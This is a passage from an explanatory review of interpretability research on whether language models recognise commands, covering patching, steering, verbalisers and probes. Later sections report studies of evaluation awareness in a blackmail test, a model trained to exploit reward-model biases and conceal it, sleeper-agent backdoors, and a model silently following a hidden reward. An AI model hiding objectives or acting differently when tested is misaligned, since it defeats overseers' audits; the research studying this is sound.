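The study used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base version has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers to instructions, and direct preference optimisation trains the result on pairs of better and worse answers.

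Four of the eight tasks formed two pairs, each with the same question but different instructions. In one pair, the model received an adjective and had to state its antonym or its comparative, so for "cold" the answers would be "hot" and "colder". In the other pair, the model received the name of an animal and had to state the animal's typical colour or whether the animal could fly. The remaining four tasks came from BigBench, a public collection of tests.

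In the target run, the question followed a meaningless filler token instead of the instruction. The researchers replaced the filler's activation, at one or more layers, with the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They measured the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks that answer first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. The table gives the largest average gain from making this replacement at one or two layers of the 1-billion-parameter models.

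| Task | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Whether the animal can fly | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Interpreting a metaphor | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Whether a reply means yes or no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Counting objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
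| Picking the sarcastic statement | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On the adjective and animal tasks, the patched activation made the right answer more likely to rank highly, so it must have carried some information about the instruction that the model could use. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such activations instruction vectors. But the gains are modest. Even a gain of 0.17 is only what an answer gets by rising from far down the list to about sixth place. On two of the BigBench tasks, the patches had no measurable effect.

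The apparent effect of an intervention also depends on the measure. On the counting task, one patch raised the base model's raw score for the right answer by 8.72 without improving the answer's rank. A large vector can raise the scores of all tokens at once, so the researchers relied mainly on rank. Anyone looking only at raw scores could have mistaken the increase for evidence that the model was using the instruction.

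### When two layers do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that some patches worked much better in combination, which they call superadditivity. This could arise if, for example, a late layer multiplies a signal for "macros" by a signal for "forbidden" and suppresses macros in proportion to the product. Suppose that without the instruction each signal is 0.1, so the product is 0.01. Patching one layer raises the first signal to 1 and the product to 0.1, a gain of 0.09. Patching another layer instead raises the second signal to 1, for the same gain. Patching both raises the product to 1, a gain of 0.99, more than five times the sum of the separate gains.

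The clearest real case is the flying task in the smaller base model. Patching layers 4 and 8 together gave the gain of 0.17, while patching any one layer alone gave at most 0.05. Someone who tested only one layer at a time would have concluded that each contributed little.

Other pairs of layers gave different results. On the colour task in the same model, layer 6 alone gave 0.11 and layer 7 alone gave 0.10, but the two together gave only 0.14, well short of their sum. On the antonym task after supervised fine-tuning, adding layer 14 to layer 3 brought no improvement over layer 3 alone.

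The paper nevertheless reports significant superadditivity in every model and task. Its criterion is lenient, because a pair of layers passes even if their joint effect only equals the sum of their separate effects, as it does when the second layer has no effect. The significance test also appears to contain an error. It scored each sample 1 if the pair passed and 0 if it didn't, so the average should have been compared with 0.5, but the published statistics match a comparison with 50. The statistic for layers 4 and 8 on the flying task implies that the pair passed in only 44 of 100 samples. Superadditivity therefore looks real for some pairs on average, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general property of instructions.

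### The same information in a base model

The study also compared how base and tuned models process an instruction. The researchers used another model to help write 200 rewordings of each instruction, then trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activation at the last token. The probe was right more than 98% of the time, and the tasks were separable in both base and tuned models. According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, a base model can form the same instruction vectors as a tuned one, but only instruction tuning enables those vectors to select the model's processing route.

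If so, a probe could find the macro ban equally easily in both models, even though only the tuned model would use it when writing the script.

To study the routes, the researchers froze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values from one run, much as Golden did, and traced paths from each input token to the answer. Tracing every path was impractical, so they followed each attention head only to the token it weighted most heavily. They kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. The heads active at the instruction's last token were nearly the same across tasks in the earliest layers but differed in later layers, as one would expect if the instruction vector selected a route.

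The evidence that base models lack this ability is much weaker. The main text contains no direct test in which a tuned model selects a route and its base version fails to. In the patching results, the smaller base model gained at least as much as its tuned versions on every task, which is hard to explain if it cannot use the vectors.

The tracing is also much less stable after the first layers, and the later layers are where the routes are supposed to diverge. The researchers compared the heads that were active when they followed one token per head with those that were active when they followed two. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers, but 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. Some of the apparent divergence between tasks could therefore depend on how many tokens the method follows.

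### Steering with an instruction's vector

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes an answer. In earlier work, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, made such vectors by comparing requests with and without an instruction. One request might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and its partner would add that the answer must be in JSON, a structured data format. For $N$ such pairs, with $x_{i,\ell}$ for the last token's activation without the instruction and $x^+_{i,\ell}$ for the one with it, the steering direction is

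$$u_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}, \qquad v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^+_{i,\ell} - x_{i,\ell}\big).$$

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to Messi. On a new request, the researchers add $c\,u_\ell$ to the activation $x'_\ell$ at every token position in one layer. For format instructions, they set

$$c = \bar z - u_\ell^\top x'_\ell,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average projection onto $u_\ell$ when the instruction is present. If the projection is normally 4 with the instruction and the new activation has a projection of 1, then $c$ is 3.

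Stolfo and colleagues tested four small models on 163 prompts about format, such as requests for lowercase text or an answer in a particular language. Without the written instruction, the models met the requirement about 10% of the time by chance, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering with the vector raised this to about 30%. The written instruction without steering produced 60% to 90%, so steering reproduced some of the instruction's effect but far from all of it. Adding steering to the written instruction noticeably helped two of the models, although in the published version they mark the improvement as statistically significant only for Phi-3.

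A vector for conciseness had a more graded effect. As its weight increased from 0 to 40, Phi-3's answer to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23, with intermediate lengths at the weights between. This is better causal evidence than a single change, because a random disturbance would be less likely to produce a graded response.

Averaging loses some details of an instruction. One type of instruction required a specific closing sentence that differed between prompts. The average vector could hardly specify which sentence, and steering often failed. Likewise, a vector averaged over many bans might represent "avoid something" without specifying macros.

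The vectors for excluding a word are the most relevant to the macro ban. Adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word *more* likely. When Stolfo and colleagues passed the vector through the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, the forbidden word's tokens scored highly. They got the models to avoid the word by subtracting a vector for *including* it. The exclusion vector had evidently captured the topic more strongly than the prohibition, although the models could often obey the same prohibition when it was given as a written instruction.

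Stolfo and colleagues also added vectors from tuned Gemma 2 models to the base versions, which then followed format instructions better. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the tuned model's vectors worked better than the base model's own. This fits part of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' account, since the base model evidently had some processing that could respond to a suitable vector. But it suggests that tuning changes the vectors themselves, in ways that a probe trained only to identify the task may not detect.

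### What attribution graphs trace

Patching and steering test particular places in the model. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, are meant to map the chain of influences behind one output. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of many units called features. Only a few features are active at once, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

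For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the attention weights and the rescaling steps at their values from the real run. With these fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a weighted contribution, which the graph shows as an arrow with a number. A graph for the first line of a script might have an arrow from a feature for "prohibited" at the token "macros" to a feature that lowers the scores of macro keywords. The researchers can test that arrow by suppressing the first feature in the original model and checking whether the keywords become more likely.

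The substitute never matches the MLPs perfectly. The graph represents the remaining difference with error nodes, which have measurable effects but no interpretation. For example, if features contributed 6 to a word's score and error nodes contributed 2, a quarter of the direct input would be unexplained. This share varies between prompts and can grow when the influences are traced further back. Researchers also usually remove weak arrows to make the graph readable.

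Attention is a larger omission for commands. With the attention weights frozen, the graph, like Golden's sum, misses any effect that "without" has by redirecting attention. Following each head to only one token, as in the OLMo-2 study, instead leaves out the paths from other tokens. With the attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 from the earlier example, it would keep the path from "macros" and discard the other two.

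Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that superadditivity makes graphs of this kind unreliable, because an arrow connects only two nodes and can't represent a joint effect. The objection doesn't hold for causal graphs in general, because a node can depend on its inputs in any way, including through their product. It does apply to graphs that give each arrow its own number and add the numbers up. In the invented example with "macros" and "forbidden", no pair of fixed numbers would correctly predict the effects of all three patches.

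### Effects that the experiment creates

A successful intervention shows what a model *can* do with an altered activation, which may differ from what it normally does. The OLMo-2 experiments replaced a filler token's activation with that of a full stop from a different sentence, sometimes at only two layers. The model would probably never reach that state by reading text, so a change in its answer might come from a pathway it doesn't use when following instructions normally.

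The exclusion vectors came from prompts that prohibited a word, yet they made the model more likely to use it. Strong steering can also damage the output without revealing anything about an instruction. Some vectors for a title in angle brackets made models repeat the bracket character, and steering for capital letters led to repetitive text. Such outputs may still pass an automatic format check.

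The search for a good intervention adds to the problem. Stolfo and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one that most improved compliance on a separate set of prompts without failing a fluency check. If no layer helped, they didn't steer at all. This is sensible engineering, but it selects layers where steering makes the model more likely to follow an instruction, whether or not the model normally represents the instruction there.

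Defenders of intervention have reasonable answers to much of this. Researchers can keep the altered activation closer to normal, as Stolfo and colleagues did by matching the average projection, although this controls only one direction out of thousands. They can also check that an effect is specific. An instruction vector for antonyms should make "hot" more likely after "cold" without also making "colder" more likely, and the paired OLMo-2 tasks suit this test well. Most importantly, they can run the reverse patch. If replacing the activation at "macros" with one from a run without the ban brings the macros back, it is less plausible that the original experiment merely activated a dormant pathway.

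Researchers can test for joint causes by patching several layers together, but the computing time needed grows quickly as they try more combinations. The smaller OLMo-2 models have 16 layers, which form 120 pairs and 560 triples. The 7-billion-parameter models have 32 layers, which form 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, and their patching experiments took about 24 hours per task. Testing every possible set of 32 layers would require more than four billion patches. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which combinations to try, so failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one. Sceptics also argue that a successful patch may fit more than one causal explanation.

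A reliable causal effect shows that the model uses an activation, but not that it has recognised a command. Suppose researchers copy the activation at "macros" from a direct command into a run without one, and the script then contains no macros. They could repeat the test with an activation from a prompt where the same sentence appears in an email that the user wants translated, so the ban doesn't apply. If copying either activation removes the macros, the activation may carry only an association between macros and avoidance. If only the first does, the model must have represented the sentence differently in the two contexts in a way that affects its behaviour, which would be much closer to evidence that it had recognised a command. The OLMo-2 experiments don't include this comparison, and every prompt in them has a clear boundary between the instruction and the question. Working agents often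 receive instructions mixed in with other text, which makes it harder to decide which token holds the complete command.

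## The case that recognition cannot yet be verified

If only the direct command removed the macros in that comparison, the result would show that the model tends to treat direct and quoted commands differently. Judging a single disputed run would still require a detector with a known error rate, and measuring that rate requires runs in which someone already knows whether the model recognised the command. Sceptics argue that nobody has such runs.

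### The missing label

Every accuracy or AUROC figure compares a detector's predictions with a set of labels. Some labels are based on the prompt, as with the injection probes and PRISM's reference lists, and record that a command was present. Others are based on the output, for example a search of the script for macros, and record whether the model complied. But a model can read a command without taking it as one, comply by accident, or recognise a command and override it. In each case, at least one of the two kinds of label is wrong about whether the model recognised the command.

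More careful prompts don't remove the difficulty, because the labels still record how the model should have read a sentence, which may differ from how it did. Suppose 100 prompts contain "write this script without macros" as a direct request, and 100 contain it in an email to be translated. The researchers label the direct requests positive and the emails negative. Unknown to them, the model takes the sentence as a command to itself in 90 of the direct requests and 20 of the emails. A flawless detector of recognition would match 90 of the positive labels and 80 of the negative ones, for a measured accuracy of 85%. A detector that only searched the prompt for the word "translate" would score 100%. The better detector is marked wrong on every run in which the model misread the sentence, and those are often the runs that an investigator cares about.

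Researchers could ask the model afterwards whether it had recognised the command and use its answer as a label, but the question may itself prompt the recognition, and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a deceptive model might lie. Reasoning that the model writes unprompted avoids the first problem, but it labels only the runs in which the model mentions the command, and a detector that works on those runs may fail on the others.

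None of this implies that existing detectors fail to track recognition. Some may track it well, but their scores can't show that they do.

### What verbalisers add to the input text

A verbaliser seems to offer a way to verify recognition, because it can describe how the model interprets a command as well as what the command was. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions contain anything that one couldn't get from the input text. They call knowledge privileged if one can access it only by inspecting a model's internal states, and not by prompting.

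The researchers studied Patchscopes and a verbaliser trained on LatentQA's questions, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Each verbaliser was based on the same model whose activations it described. The questions asked for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the ordinary model the original text and the question, without the activations.

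With Llama, the LatentQA verbaliser and the model given only text each answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly, even though it had one attempt for each of the verbaliser's layers and an answer counted as correct if any attempt was right. With Ministral, the figures were 61% for LatentQA, 68% for text alone and 27% for Patchscopes. The LatentQA verbaliser scored higher than the text baseline in some categories, such as athletes' sports for Llama (84% against 76%), but lower in others.

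Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With all the activations at layer 15, this method averaged 64% over the six categories, compared with 61% for the LatentQA verbaliser at the same layer. A verbaliser could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that verbalisers work this way.

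To find out where the answers came from, the researchers needed facts that only the model under study had been trained on. They invented people, gave each a home country and five favourites (food, drink, music, sport and board game), and trained Llama on made-up biographies and interviews. In one version of the data, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and the LatentQA verbaliser identified 42% of the favourite board games and 33% of the favourite kinds of music. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new model, those figures fell to 1% and 6%. The verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. In a third version, with fictional names and attributes, both verbalisers scored zero on every attribute.

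The activations contained some of the missing information. In a follow-up with more fictional people, a linear probe averaged 25% on people absent from its training data, compared with 10% for guessing. The LatentQA verbaliser still scored zero, even though the researchers had first trained it on text about such people.

These experiments covered factual questions and two fairly early methods, so they don't establish that PRISM or the natural language autoencoders have the same fault. But they show how a convincing description of recognition could arise without any recognition in the model under study. If a verbaliser can recover "write this script without macros" from an activation, it can itself infer that macros are forbidden and that the assistant should comply. The description would then reflect the verbaliser's interpretation of the sentence.

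### Why presence is cheap evidence

Recovering the sentence may be easier than it sounds. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard transformer language models are almost always injective, meaning that they give different prompts different activations.

Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's final activation in a model with parameters $\theta$. The squared distance between the two activations is

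$$h(\theta) = \big\|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\big\|^2.$$

The usual components of a transformer are all real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing in. Finding a single $\theta$ that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. For example, the last token could attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. The final step is to show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't collapse the range of possible parameters onto that measure-zero set in a finite number of steps.

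The proof assumes exact real numbers, but models in practice use rounded ones, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model or layer they tested.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations of every token at one layer. Starting with the first token, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves on to the next. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds. The theorem implies that the last token's activation alone would be enough in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovery as a problem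 with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

Nikolaou and colleagues regard this as a sound foundation for probing, because a probe's failure can't mean that the information was missing. But the theorem also covers untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow instructions, yet it has different activations for "write this script with macros" and "write this script without macros". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions, which would mean that the probabilities for the next word also identify the whole prompt. If untrained networks and lists of probabilities can pass a test for whether information is present, passing it is very weak evidence of recognition. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued many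 kinds of information in activations without settling what can be concluded from their presence.

The warning applies much more strongly to powerful readouts than to simple ones. Two activations can differ slightly in a direction that nothing in the model responds to, and a linear probe would probably miss the difference. Injectivity also can't explain why Wen and colleagues' instruction detector did so much better on Llama after instruction training, since both versions of the model should preserve the text. A verbaliser with billions of parameters is much more capable than such a detector of interpreting the text itself.

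### Several explanations for the same network

Interventions test what the model does with an activation rather than what someone can extract from it, so they seem to avoid this problem. But a successful intervention can have more than one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, and not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so we can ask which one the network uses.

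The researchers enumerated every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the network's values at those places with ones from another input, made the same replacement in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs agreed. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

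The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the subnetwork method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, because they learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

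Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more sweeping result about the same kind of test. Researchers usually have to transform an activation before they can swap one of its intermediate values, since the value may be spread over many neurons. They call the transformation an alignment map. If the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

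- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be arranged to follow the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, injectivity, means that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value from that input, and then find an activation that produces the required output.

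The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia language models with 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

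Restricting the map to linear functions therefore blocks the trivial matches, but it also assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They also describe the proof's perfect map as an extreme case of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Both results weaken the experiments on commands less than they seem to. The OLMo-2 patches copied whole activations and the steering experiments added fixed vectors, so neither used a flexible map. An investigator also doesn't need to know the model's entire algorithm. If every explanation that fits the test results includes a step that represents the ban as binding, it doesn't matter which of them is true. But this is hard to establish, because nobody can list all the possible explanations for a large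 language model. The comparison with a quoted email can distinguish a binding ban from a mere association between macros and avoidance, but it may fail to distinguish some other pair of explanations.

### Moving a belief that nobody can observe

A researcher who can't observe a belief can still try to change it and check whether the readout changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach with Claude Opus 4.6 to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They say that the model's true belief is unobservable.

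In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and gave no sign in its reasoning that it suspected a test. But an autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and generated a description for each token. Another language model then checked the descriptions for references to a test. If any of the 50 contained one, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. The hand grading checked whether the automatic grader read the descriptions correctly, but not whether the descriptions were true.

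They first compared evaluations with ordinary use, expecting the model to suspect a test more often during evaluations. The readout flagged 2 of 50 (4%) internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. But 5% is only slightly above 4%, and with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on ordinary coding work runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

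Next, they steered the model at every layer with a vector made from a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised the readout and subtracting it lowered the readout on all six evaluations, including two sets of exam questions on which the model wrote nothing about being tested. But the verbaliser reads the same residual stream that the researchers had altered, so it may simply have described the vector they added.

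Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The readout stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting also removed formatting typical of exams, so a readout that tracked only the formatting would also have fallen.

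The three results are stronger together than separately. Steering left the prompts unchanged, so exam formatting can't explain why the readout rose. Rewriting added no vector, so the verbaliser can't have been describing an added vector. But the readout may track whether the idea of a test is prominent in the activations, regardless of whether the model thinks it is being tested, and this would explain all three results. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but a model could notice that a question resembles those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without believing it was being tested.

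The two flagged coding transcripts support this rival explanation. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so testing was the topic and not the model's situation. They resemble the email containing a ban on macros, and the readout got both wrong. Two cases can't settle the matter, but researchers could test the explanation better by collecting a larger set of conversations that discuss evaluations but are clearly ordinary work, and of evaluations that never mention testing, and seeing which the readout flags.

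The readout also missed test awareness that the model had stated in writing. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written statements did. One reason is that it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens next to a written statement didn't mention the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readout moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and flagging a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary choice. The experiment also doesn't provide an error rate for a single transcript.

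In another experiment, the researchers tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector.

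This is better evidence about an instruction than the awareness results, because it links the content of a description to what the model did next. It shows that the model used something the autoencoder could translate, but not whether the model treated the formula as a rule, a hint or part of a test. The behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

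### Models with a known hidden objective

Li and colleagues solved the label problem for facts by training the facts into the model. Researchers can do the same with an objective. Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study described 52 biases supposedly shared by the systems that score language models' answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

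Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to discover why the model behaved oddly. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases. Agents that could use an autoencoder and talk to the model did this without seeing the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found autoencoder descriptions that called this a known bias. Some even named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it.

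This improves on labels taken from the prompt, because the researchers knew what the model had learned and the prompt didn't reveal it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku model, so its own weights also contained the Oxford study. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might have supplied the name from those weights. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts would help check this. If its output still mentioned the Oxford study, the information must have come from the verbaliser.

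The label also applies to the whole model, not to each run. Training can establish that the model learned to exploit the biases, but it might write a particular chocolate recipe out of habit, without representing the objective at the time. Anthropic's sleeper agents come closer to a label for each run, since the year in the prompt determines whether the hidden rule applies, and vulnerable code shows that the model acted on it. But if the model writes secure code despite the trigger, the researchers can't tell whether it missed the trigger or registered it and did nothing.

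## Whether recognising a command can be told apart from obeying it

A model's output can't show whether it missed a command or ignored it. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for other evidence in the activations of four open models from 2023 and 2024. The models are dated, but the experiment illustrates why predicting obedience differs from detecting recognition.

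### Predicting compliance before the answer begins

The researchers combined five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé. The instructions required certain keywords, banned certain keywords, set how often a keyword had to appear, asked for placeholders, or specified the closing sentence. A program could check compliance with each by matching text. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer would comply.

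On tasks that were not in the training data, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the four models. On a type of instruction that was not in the training data, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing. Using 25 types of instruction instead of five gave similar results. Keyword bans, the type most like a ban on macros, were among the hardest. Probes trained on the other types scored between 0.41 and 0.56 on them, depending on the model and layer.

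Heo and colleagues use "knowing internally" to mean that the activations contain information that correlates with success, which is weaker than recognition. Every prompt contained an instruction that applied to the model, so the experiment had no cases where the instruction was meant for someone else. A model could recognise all 500 instructions but fail to follow the harder ones, and the probe would still have successes and failures to distinguish.

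The gap between new tasks and new types also suggests a simple explanation for the high scores. Some types of instruction are easier than others, and one of the models, Phi-3, met the keyword-frequency requirement every time. Suppose a model obeys one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, with 100 prompts of each. Of the 120 successes, 75% come from the easy type. Of the 80 failures, 87.5% come from the hard type. A probe that only identifies the type, and scores the easy one higher, has an AUROC of

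$$0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) \approx 0.81,$$

where the second term counts ties as half. That is in the middle of the reported range, even though the probe can't tell any two prompts of the same type apart. On a type it had never seen, it would have nothing to go on and would fall to about 0.5. The real probes may have done more than this, but only scores computed within each type could show it.

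The researchers also investigated what the probe's direction represents. They took 20 prompts with keyword bans and made the task more familiar, made the ban easier to follow, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Of these changes, rewording shifted the activations most closely along the probe's direction in the two Llama 2 models tested. A direction that represented "this ban applies to me" should depend little on wording. However, wording may also affect whether a model recognises a command, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

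Adding the direction to the activations raised compliance by two to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral 7B, while random directions lowered it slightly in every model. But the researchers added the direction at the last layer, after which the model only converts the activation into scores for the next word. The change could therefore affect which words the model chose, but not how the earlier layers had processed the instruction.

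A later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), also predicts success from activations at the end of the prompt, but it isn't a replication because it concerns success at solving problems. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. The paper attributes this gap to reasoning leaving the signal in a form that a linear probe can't read. Another possibility is that some outcomes are settled only during the long reasoning that follows the prompt, so no probe at the end of the prompt could predict them reliably.

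### Robots that encode one target and reach for another

Recognition without obedience is easier to look for in robots, because researchers can name a different object and watch which one the arm picks up. Jiang, Cao and colleagues did this with four robot-control models in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). Each simulated scene contained six objects, and the original instruction named the one the model had learned to pick up there. When the researchers named another visible, reachable object, the models still went for the original in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models behaved similarly on real robots.

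Language did affect the models. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%. Naming another object also changed the movements that the researchers decoded from intermediate layers with a version of the logit lens for actions. Linear probes accurately recovered the named object from the activations, even though the arm usually reached for a different one.

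This shows that the information is present, but the instruction had already supplied the object's name. To recognise the request, a model would also have to represent a particular object on the table as the one to pick up. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in OpenWAM, a model that predicts future camera images as well as movements. The probe used the activation for each small patch of the image to predict whether the patch belonged to the requested object or to another candidate. Every scene appeared with instructions for different objects, so the right answer for the same patch changed with the instruction, and a probe that ignored the instruction would score exactly 50%.

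In the original model, the probe scored 51.5%, averaged over all layers and reading points. The researchers then trained the model on demonstrations that began with identical images but led to different actions, depending on the instruction. This raised the probe's score to 77.5%, which the paper reports alongside a rise in the model's success rate from 11.05% to 47.76%. According to the appendix, however, the 77.5% and 47.76% figures come from different versions of the trained model.

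| Measurement | Original model | 10,000 training updates | 50,000 updates, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, main set of scenes | 51.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Probe accuracy, 36 test instructions | 51.4% | 65.9% | – |
| Success on the same 36 instructions | 7.2% | 44.9% | – |

The matched comparison in the last two rows shows the same pattern, with a smaller gain in decodability. The link is much weaker for individual instructions. When the researchers controlled for the model, an increase of one standard deviation in probe accuracy was associated with roughly triple the odds of success, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Within each model, the correlation was about 0.3 and not statistically significant. High probe accuracy on one instruction is therefore poor evidence that the robot will carry it out.

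Ji and colleagues propose that the instruction competes with a habit learned in training. Suppose the instruction names object A, but the habit favours B. In their account, A's activation is its appearance $v_A$ plus an instruction signal $I$, and B's is $v_B$ plus a habit signal $P$. If the instruction names B instead, $I$ moves to B and everything else stays put. Subtracting B's activation from A's under each instruction gives

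$$\Delta_A = v_A - v_B - P + I, \qquad \Delta_B = v_A - v_B - P - I, \qquad I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}.$$

If the two differences along some direction are −17 and −23, the instruction adds or subtracts 3, depending on which object it names, and everything else contributes −20. The model has registered which object the instruction names, but the effect is too small to outweigh the model's usual tendency.

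To test this, the researchers added 32 times $I$ to the patches showing the requested object. On a set of picking tasks, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the gripper reached the right object in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%. Shifting the habit signal towards the requested object worked about as well.

These effects are large enough that the instruction signal is unlikely to be irrelevant to behaviour. But the researchers had to choose the patches, so the intervention itself marked the right object in the image, and perhaps any strong signal there would attract the arm. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size to the same patches would show how much of the effect depends on $I$. Adding 32 times the normal signal also takes the model well outside its usual states.

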